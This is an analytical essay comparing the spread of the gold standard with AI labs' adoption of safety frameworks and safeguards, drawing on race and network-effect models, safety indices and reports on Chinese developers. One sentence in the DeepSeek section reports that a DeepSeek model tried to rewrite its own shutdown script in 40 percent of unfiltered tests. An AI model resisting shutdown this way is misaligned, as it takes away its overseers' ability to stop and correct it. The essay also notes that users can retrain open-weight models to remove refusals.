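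*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several ways in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A telephone reaches more people, a popular type of computer gets more software, and a common make of car is easier to get repaired. The size of a product's network of users depends on whether it works with other firms' products. Owners of two brands of computer belong to the same network only if the same programs run on both.

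People often have to choose before they know how large a network will become. Buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model therefore act on their expectations, and the same market can have several outcomes in which those expectations turn out to be right. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product and it does dominate, but with other expectations several firms share the market. The German fear of isolation on silver was partly self-fulfilling in this way, since Germany's switch to gold helped bring about the French decision that Germans had feared.

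Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would leave people better off overall, while small firms tend to favour it. Britain behaved much like a large firm in 1867, when it declined to alter the sovereign for a common coinage. A leading lab might be lukewarm about a common safety standard for a similar reason, if part of its appeal is being more careful than its rivals.

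*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers what happens when an older standard already has users. If users can only switch gradually, the first to switch bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with the rest, so a better standard may never be adopted. But a new standard can also spread too readily, because those still on the old one are stranded once the others leave. Silver went through both stages. Few countries left it before 1870, and those still on it after 1873 were stranded.

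The economist W. Brian Arthur did much to develop the idea of lock-in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. If slightly more people happen to drive on the left, others do better to join them, and soon everyone drives on the left. Nobody could have predicted which side they would settle on, and the left need not be the better one. Even so, a small reward for driving on the right would not persuade anyone to switch.

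In the formal model in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose that this preference is worth 6 to each person, and that every earlier user of a technology makes it worth 1 more. Someone who prefers A will still choose B once B is more than 6 users ahead. From then on everybody chooses B, so a chance run of early arrivals can lock all later arrivals into one technology. Arthur adds that expectations about what later arrivals will choose can make lock-in more likely.

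In the basic model, nobody can wait before choosing, and nobody promotes either technology. Governments and labs can wait and can promote the option they prefer, so they also have to consider how others will respond to their choice.

### A country choosing a metal

The simple model used so far has left out one cost of joining gold, which is that a silver country gave up its steady exchange rates with other silver countries. An invented example can include this. Suppose that France no longer links the two metals, that matching all its trading partners is worth 10 to a country, and that switching costs 2. If *s* is the share of its trade with gold countries and the rest is with silver countries, then:

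- staying on silver is worth 10 × (1 − *s*)
- switching to gold is worth 10 × *s* − 2

Switching to gold is better for a country when *s*, the share of its trade with gold countries, is above 60 percent. At 45 percent, staying on silver is worth 5.5 and switching only 2.5, so the country stays. If a partner that accounts for 20 percent of its trade then adopts gold, *s* rises to 65 percent. Staying is now worth 3.5 and switching 4.5, so the country switches too.

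With the same numbers, a country already on gold would have to pay 2 to return to silver, so it would switch only if gold's share of its trade fell below 40 percent. Between 40 and 60 percent, a country is locked in to whichever metal it already uses. Two countries with identical trade could therefore stay on different metals indefinitely because of choices they made long before.

Trade may have done less to keep real countries on the old standard than this example assumes, since Meissner found no sign that trading with countries on the old metal delayed the adoption of gold.

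### Two labs choosing a safeguard

Suppose two labs each earn 5 and a safeguard costs 1, again using invented numbers. If only one lab adopts the safeguard, the other takes business worth 2 from that lab, perhaps because a model without the safeguard is cheaper or refuses fewer requests. If neither adopts it, each lab expects to lose 3 from serious accidents and misuse anywhere in the industry. Each lab that adopts it lowers this loss by 1.5 for both labs.

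If both labs adopt the standard, each earns 5 − 1 = 4. If neither does, each earns 5 − 3 = 2. If only one adopts it, that lab earns 5 − 1 − 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the other lab earns 5 + 2 − 1.5 = 5.5. The table shows what one lab earns in each case.

| | Rival adopts | Rival holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Lab adopts | 4 | 0.5 |
| Lab holds out | 5.5 | 2 |

Both labs would rather have the safeguard everywhere than nowhere, but each earns 1.5 more by holding out, whatever its rival does. A leader that adopts the safeguard therefore doesn't change the other lab's incentive to hold out. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and unlike the gold example it has no tipping point.

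Rivalry discourages adoption more than the price of the safeguard does. If neither lab could take business from the other, each would adopt the safeguard on its own, spending 1 to save itself 1.5. With rivalry, adopting also costs a lab 2 in business that it either loses or fails to win. The safeguard saves the rival 1.5 as well, but the lab doesn't count that.

A penalty for holding out can change this. Suppose any lab that holds out loses 2, no matter who imposes the penalty. Holding out is then worth 3.5 if the rival adopts the standard and 0 if it doesn't, so adopting is better in both cases. Any penalty above 1.5 has this effect without anyone having to lead.

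The result is different if a lab is penalised for holding out only once its rival has adopted, for example because customers come to expect a safeguard after one large lab has introduced it. If neither lab has the safeguard, a lab still does better to hold out, earning 2 rather than 0.5. If one has it, the other does better to follow, earning 4 rather than 3.5. There are now two stable outcomes, one where neither lab adopts and one where both do, and a leader can move the industry from the first to the second. The leader's earnings fall from 2 to 0.5 until the other lab follows, then rise to 4. This resembles the position of a silver country whose partners were moving to gold. For AI, the question is whether a lab loses more by holding out once another lab has adopted.

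### Models of AI races

The table assumes two labs and a single yes-or-no choice. Formal models of AI races relax these assumptions in various ways, and some are less discouraging about what a leader can do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

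If there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With *e* back at 1, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent when the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that is only just ahead feels it would lose its lead by being careful.

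The paper doesn't consider what happens if a team commits itself in advance, but the answer follows from its assumptions. Suppose one of the two teams binds itself to full precautions, the other believes it, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. The other team's best reply is to raise its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now take more precautions and still beat its slower rival. The risk of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. Even the committed team benefits, although it wins only a third of the time, because it never causes a disaster when it wins.

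So a lab's restraint can lead a rival to take more care even if the rival gains nothing from having the same standard. The size of this effect depends heavily on the model, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a much weaker response. In his model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable during a dangerous period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs use 50 percent, get through the period in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that was best for the labs jointly, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to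 57 percent. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk.

Gan traces this to how much safety a lab demands in return for a month's delay. It will accept the delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (a measure of the total risk) by more than

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With Gan's numbers, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule, it is just *r*, or 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from competition to win the market. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates.

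These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50 percent. The prize's importance is therefore partly built into the assumptions. When he lowers the risk of catastrophe to 25 percent, the prize's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule falls from 65 percent to 44 percent, averaged across two ways of calculating it. It is also uncertain whether rivals would slow down or speed up if one lab slowed down slightly. They slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it isn't.

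Gan finds that if every lab raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also race harder, because racing would be less dangerous. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4 percent. A safety standard that every lab adopts could therefore still achieve less than its designers expect if it doesn't limit the pace of development.

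*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may release AI too early when there is an advantage in being first, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though its expected value to them is negative.

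*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to AGI, offers one explanation for such behaviour. If a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally no matter who caused it, fear of it gives none of them a reason to let a rival go first. This claim seems too strong when a competitor's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, as it does in the two-lab example.

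### When a race has two stable outcomes

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to tipping. Two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

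The outcome depends on how dangerous it would be to race:

| Danger of racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and "pacing", in which the firms keep level with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the danger is 0.9, so both outcomes are stable. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. If the leader slows for a while against a rival that always races, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Slowing down is more profitable only if the leader expects its rival to slow down too after catching up.

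In the middle range, then, the firms do gain from matching each other, but the gain depends on each firm expecting the other to respond to what it does, not on both using the same standard. A threat to resume racing is one way to keep both firms matching.

Public statements suggest that some people in the industry would like joint restraint. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. But such statements are easy to make, and some critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the established firms. The statements also fit both the prisoners' dilemma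 and the case with two stable outcomes. In a prisoners' dilemma, labs need something like a penalty to make them slow down, whereas in the other case it might be enough for each lab to become confident that the rest will slow down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. They tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices, and those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. The level of risk did not have the effect the researchers had predicted. Companies may not behave like the participants, but if they do, the labs furthest behind would be the least likely to follow a careful leader.

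### Who bears the harm?

A country that stayed off gold mostly harmed itself. Esteves and Ploeckl show that the exchange rates of silver currencies against the pound fluctuated much more from the early 1870s, with the worst swings in 1890, 1893 and 1897, when the price of silver changed sharply. Countries that joined, however, harmed others by pushing down their prices.

The incentives are roughly reversed for labs. A lab that doesn't adopt a safeguard saves its cost and may gain customers, while everyone bears the added danger. The gold standard could therefore spread further than its users would have chosen together, whereas a costly safeguard will probably spread less than the labs themselves would like.

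However, whether a lab gains from matching its rivals depends on the kind of harm. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that some accidents, such as a model giving bad health advice, become more common as more people use the model. A lab that prevents these accidents protects its own users whatever its rivals do, so it has no need to wait for other labs and no extra reason to act once they have.

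Deliberate misuse may be closer to the gold standard. Someone who is refused help with a weapon by one model can try another, so a safeguard may achieve little until every capable model has it. Suppose in the two-lab example that the expected loss stays at 3 until both labs adopt and then disappears, and that a hold-out takes only 1 from its rival. If neither adopts, each earns 2, and a lab that adopts alone earns 0. But once one lab has adopted, the other earns 4 by following and 3 by holding out. The first lab can therefore lead its rival to adopt without any penalty for holding out, because the danger disappears only when the second lab adopts too.

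This is probably the best case for the proposition based on the harm alone, but it depends on there being only two labs. With eight, the danger would remain until the last lab adopted the standard, so each would need to expect all the others to join. Labs must also expect to bear enough of the loss themselves to have a reason to join, but much of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people unconnected to any lab.

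### What can rivals see?

A lab can't check a rival's safety measures as simply as someone could check a country's commitment to gold by asking to exchange its notes for the metal. Williams and colleagues explain that companies may keep their measures confidential for commercial or security reasons, and that watching how a model behaves won't reveal some of them, such as steps the lab took before release. Two labs may also get equal protection from different techniques. Labs seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. They have sometimes tested each other's models, which helps, but both sides have to agree to it.

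In the two-lab example, a lab could announce the safeguard, leave it out and collect 5.5 until someone noticed. A penalty on hold-outs would not deter the lab if nobody could identify it as one. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar problem when firms can develop models in secret before releasing them. If the danger of racing is moderate, pacing lasts only when the delay before release is short, because a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

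Secrecy is a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model because information lets a firm notice when its rival has stopped cooperating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice, and cannot respond afterwards. Ideally, labs would show rivals that their safeguards are in place without showing how close the race is. Safety frameworks make this difficult, because a lab can't prove that a safeguard is not yet due without revealing something about what its model can do.

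### Does a larger leader have more pull?

Countries had more reason to adopt gold when a large trading partner used it, but labs don't trade with one another in this way. In the two-lab example, a larger leader mainly means more business for a hold-out to take. If the hold-out could take 4 instead of 2, its gain from holding out would rise from 1.5 to 3.5. A large lab might still influence other labs through what its customers, suppliers or regulators come to expect of them, but that influence would have to outweigh the business at stake.

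It is also unclear whether any lab is large enough, or will lead for long enough, to draw others to its standard. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically holds such a position for only a few months. The OECD describes the market as highly concentrated but says data on market shares are hard to obtain. If the eight shared the market equally, each would have 12.5 percent. Even Britain, with its long lead in trade and finance, had attracted few followers to the gold standard by 1870.

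More competitors also make restraint harder in Gan's model. For a lab to accept a month's delay, the hazard must fall by at least 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Gan assumes here that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others enter, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

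Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken a leader further. They have tended to trail the best closed models by months rather than years. A closed lab's safeguard therefore keeps a dangerous ability out of reach only until an open-weight model gains it, unless that model's developer has also found a way to protect it. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, and later changes to the developer's policy won't affect the copies they already have. Countries that stayed on silver did not undo the benefits of gold for other countries in this way.

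But openness could in theory slow the race itself. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability research immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule because none could get ahead. Real releases are delayed and leave some research private, so part of the race would remain. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### Can safety win customers and staff?

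A safeguard need not drive business away, though the two-lab example assumes it does. Williams and colleagues suggest that a lab known for safety may earn a "trust premium" that attracts customers, partners and talented staff. It may also be better prepared for future regulation and suffer less damage to its reputation if something goes wrong. Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its practices is an example of this premium.

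Suppose the lab with the safeguard takes 2 from the hold-out, rather than losing 2 to it. A lab that adopts alone then earns 5 − 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 4.5, and the hold-out earns 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. Each lab still earns 4 if both adopt and 2 if neither does. Adopting is now better whatever the rival does, so the safeguard should spread without a penalty or a tipping point. A leader might still speed this up by showing the others that customers care about the safeguard.

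This is a serious reply to the prisoners' dilemma, but it describes competition for reputation more than a network effect, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" does. The leader earns 4.5 while it is alone and 4 once its rival catches up. A lab that competes on safety may therefore want to stay ahead, which could push standards up further. Or it may prefer that its rivals don't catch up, as Katz and Shapiro found for firms with good reputations.

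Whether a safeguard wins or loses customers probably depends on the safeguard. A company choosing an AI model can see whether it is reliable and will ask what happens to its data. It has less reason to ask how well the lab protects the model's weights from theft, and a filter that blocks dangerous biology may annoy legitimate researchers while most other customers notice no benefit. Competition for customers is therefore more likely to spread safeguards that protect customers than those that protect everyone else. Recruits may be better judges of safeguards that protect everyone else, since many of them understand the risks, but until they work at a lab they too have to rely largely on what it tells them.

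## How far has one lab's safety framework spread?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2026 at least twelve other companies had published their own. The frameworks have similar outlines but commit the companies to quite different things. It is hard to tell how many companies were following Anthropic, because most had promised at an international summit to publish a framework.

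### From one policy to thirteen

The idea for frontier safety policies came from METR, an outside organization, in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic on the first one. METR then published a more general proposal in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

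Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

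Many of the frameworks appeared around that deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, so at most five had one when the year began. METR had already counted twelve in March, so at least seven companies published theirs within about three months. METR's count was still twelve in December.

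The latest addition is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published a summary of its risk management policy on 3 December 2026. That makes at least thirteen companies. The number may be higher because California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

Counts differ mainly because researchers disagree about what to include. Williams and colleagues listed thirteen organisations in October 2025, when most others listed twelve, because they included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute that wrote its framework as a model for developers to adopt. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published documents, leaves out Samsung and IBM, which both signed in Seoul and published something. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices, and IBM only summarised its existing practices. The list names six other signatories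 that had published no framework, including the French developer Mistral. Zhang and colleagues counted eight signatories that had not kept their promise, presumably because they included IBM and Samsung.

It is also unclear which version of Anthropic's policy other labs are supposed to have adopted. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. The British sovereign, by contrast, contained the same weight of gold the whole time other countries were joining the gold standard.

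### What the frameworks share

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve companies describe safeguards for the models they release, some form of oversight, and how they will update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine say when or how often they will test their models. Only seven say they will try to bring out everything a model can do when they test it, though a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe.

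Only six companies have policies with all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere's policy has four. So even when counting by form, either twelve or six companies had adopted something like Anthropic's policy by the end of 2025, depending on how many of the elements a policy must have to count.

The companies mostly worry about the same dangers. The most common in METR's comparison are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons at that time.

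The companies set their thresholds at different levels, though. Microsoft has four levels of risk for weapons, and a model reaches the "high" level if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with, for example, a science education. That level is close to Anthropic's threshold. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If another company's model already offers the same help, a model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Meta's, although Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

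Thresholds have not steadily become easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework became less precise when the company revised it in September 2025. The previous version gave an example of how much a model would have to speed up AI research, which was to double the 2020–24 rate of progress. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates".

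The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies also differ in how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold, and how far they would go if a model proved too dangerous. Some would pause development, while others would also delete the model's weights. Stelling and colleagues found that companies are more specific about protecting weights from theft than about preventing misuse of a released model. A company that copied its peers' best practice would score 74 percent on protecting weights and 40 percent on preventing misuse. They suggest that this is because security teams can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, which has few equivalents for the misuse of AI.

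The companies' frameworks differ most in who makes the decisions. G42 has a board of senior officers to make them and promises annual outside audits. Naver, a South Korean company, leaves the final decision to its board of directors or the board's risk committee. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the company's safety advisory group. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues studied, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

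On 16 of the 65 criteria used by Stelling and colleagues, a company outside the five leading developers got the best score. This doesn't look like a single strict standard spreading from one leader. The researchers also point out that smaller companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### Two sets of marks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The scores covered only what a company had written in its framework, and the researchers gave higher scores for firm commitments than for phrases like "we may consider". A company could score well for having a threshold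 even if the threshold was far too high.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Others include risk assessment and current harms. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across the six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades.

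The table sets these results beside the number of METR's nine elements that each company had in December 2025.

| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | Score on 65 criteria | Index grade for framework | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C | C |
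| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D | F |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | No framework | – | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | – | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework then | – | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | – | F | F |

Companies with more of the common elements tend to score higher, but the six that have all nine score from 18 to 34 percent, so having every element is a weak indicator of how much a company has committed itself to.

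The two assessments agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks, but disagree about whether Meta's is better than Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework describes possible attacks in more detail and leaves the company less discretion. The index's experts did their own grading, but the index took its indicators for frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study. The agreement on the leaders is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which it ranked third.

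Three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed the index overall. DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework when the experts graded them, but xAI did. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also had none, yet they received a D− for frameworks because the experts gave some credit for signing safety commitments and having safety teams. The overall grades also reflect matters that have little to do with frameworks, such as military work and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The failing grades are therefore better evidence of a company's general safety practice than of whether it has adopted the standard.

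xAI's case shows how far form and conduct can diverge. In an earlier edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, going by the company's own answers to a survey. But xAI had released its Grok 4 model that summer without a model card, the document that usually reports test results, although its framework promised to share such results. The experts who graded it in 2026 found no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about release.

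The better labs also fall short in practice. According to the 2026 index, none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after staff had been using it widely for some time.

### Chinese developers

Three Chinese companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Seoul commitments. None had published a framework by the end of 2025, and Z.ai still had none in summer 2026. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments to test their models for safety before release. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version that also calls for assessing misuse "in frontier fields".

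Leading Chinese developers have published safety results for few of their models. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of these developers released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

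One reason may be that Chinese developers must satisfy a regulator before release. Since August 2023 the government has required providers of public chatbots and similar services to register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues note that these rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, much less with catastrophic risks. But a company that already needs official approval has less reason to publish its own policy, and its domestic rivals gain no obvious advantage by publishing one.

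The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, was the first sign of change. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and sets "yellow lines" that trigger extra protection and "red lines" that a model must not cross. Anthropic's policy uses the same if-then idea under different names.

DeepSeek's policy came 17 months later. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy names four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and sorts unreleased models into three tiers. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will approve models separately for its own online service and for public download. This is a sensible adaptation for a developer that releases its weights.

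DeepSeek seems to have modeled its policy on European and Chinese frameworks rather than on Anthropic's policy. Its four areas of risk are nearly the same as those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its title uses the EU's term "systemic risk". ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also refers to the red lines in an updated version of the Shanghai framework. Chinese officials were moving in the same direction. In September 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which includes principles for grading AI risks.

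The policy also appeared about a week after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests run without the provider's filters. The bad publicity might have led DeepSeek to publish sooner, but a week is a short time to write and approve such a policy from scratch.

### Did the others follow Anthropic?

Anthropic says that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". That description fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight. Anthropic isn't a neutral source on this, because it had hoped for this outcome when it published the policy.

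Several other things could explain the same dates. The UK government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI had a government request to consider as well as a rival's example. Google DeepMind published its framework in the month of the Seoul summit. The companies that published in February 2025 had promised to do so by then. They also had reason to expect regulation, because the EU was drafting a code of practice that calls for such frameworks. The EU completed the code that July.

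The labs also shared an adviser, METR, which has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. METR (2025) offers developers a free template, drawn mainly from the EU code and partly from the elements that existing frameworks share. A company that used it could end up with a policy similar to Anthropic's without having read Anthropic's.

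It is also hard to tell why countries joined the gold standard when they did, but Meissner could at least compare each country with itself as its trade with gold countries changed. There is no similar measure of how exposed each lab is to Anthropic, and there are only about a dozen labs to compare.

The timing of adoption looks much more like companies keeping a promise than like tipping, although a burst of adoption could be a sign of either. This burst coincided with a deadline. If labs had adopted frameworks because their rivals' frameworks were putting them at a disadvantage, the pressure on the remaining labs should have been greatest in the spring of 2025, when twelve companies had one, but METR's count stopped rising then.

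The list of adopters suggests the same. All twelve companies on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, and neither had a framework at the end of 2025. But companies willing to publish a framework were probably also the most willing to sign. The pledge was also not enough on its own, since eight signatories published nothing that METR would count.

Anthropic's example may have made the pledge possible. The Seoul commitments have the same structure as its policy, and governments may have found it easier to ask for something a leading lab was already doing. If so, Anthropic deserves some credit for the later frameworks, though METR's proposal had the same structure and came out in the same month as Anthropic's policy. Even then, the frameworks would have spread differently from the gold standard, because the other labs would have published to keep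 a promise to governments, not because Anthropic's move had increased the disadvantages of holding out.

Copied details would be stronger evidence of imitation than a shared outline. Anthropic's policy had some unusual features that neither METR's nine elements nor the Seoul commitments required. At the time of the 65-criteria study, Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to describe a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. It was also the only one with a clear oversight body outside its board of directors, and the only one to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that might stop staff from raising safety concerns. The other companies had adopted the general idea but mostly not these details.

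G42's framework comes closest to an exception. Like Anthropic's policy, it provides for anonymous reports of non-compliance, yearly outside reviews, and outside advice on tests and safeguards. But SaferAI helped write it, so these features may have come from a shared adviser. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons also resembles Anthropic's in wording, since both refer to people with a basic technical background, but two labs thinking about the same kind of attacker could easily arrive at that phrase separately.

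The most direct evidence would be drafts, emails or minutes showing why each company decided to publish a safety framework. Japan's parliamentary debates provide such evidence for its move to gold, but little is public for the labs. Amodei's account of how recruits influence Anthropic's rivals is relevant, but it comes from the lab that benefits from the claim and would be more convincing if someone at a rival confirmed it.

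Anthropic's example probably had some influence on OpenAI and perhaps on Google DeepMind, which compete with it most closely. The Seoul pledge better explains why the larger group published safety frameworks in early 2025.

### Copying particular safeguards

It is easier to test one lab's influence with a single safeguard that it introduced before anyone required it than with a whole framework. Anthropic's classifiers for biological-weapons content are the best candidate. Its researchers published their method in January 2025, and the lab deployed the classifiers, along with stronger security, when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, but it doesn't name the companies.

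Bengio and colleagues confirm part of this, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse during 2025, including tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the models in question, came out in August, three months after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The three labs may have acted alike because they reached a similar level of capability at about the same time, rather than through imitation. Each acted because its own tests could no longer rule out that its model might help someone make a biological weapon, which is the situation its framework was written for. Imitation would be the more likely explanation if OpenAI or Google DeepMind had added the classifiers to a model that was still well short of its threshold.

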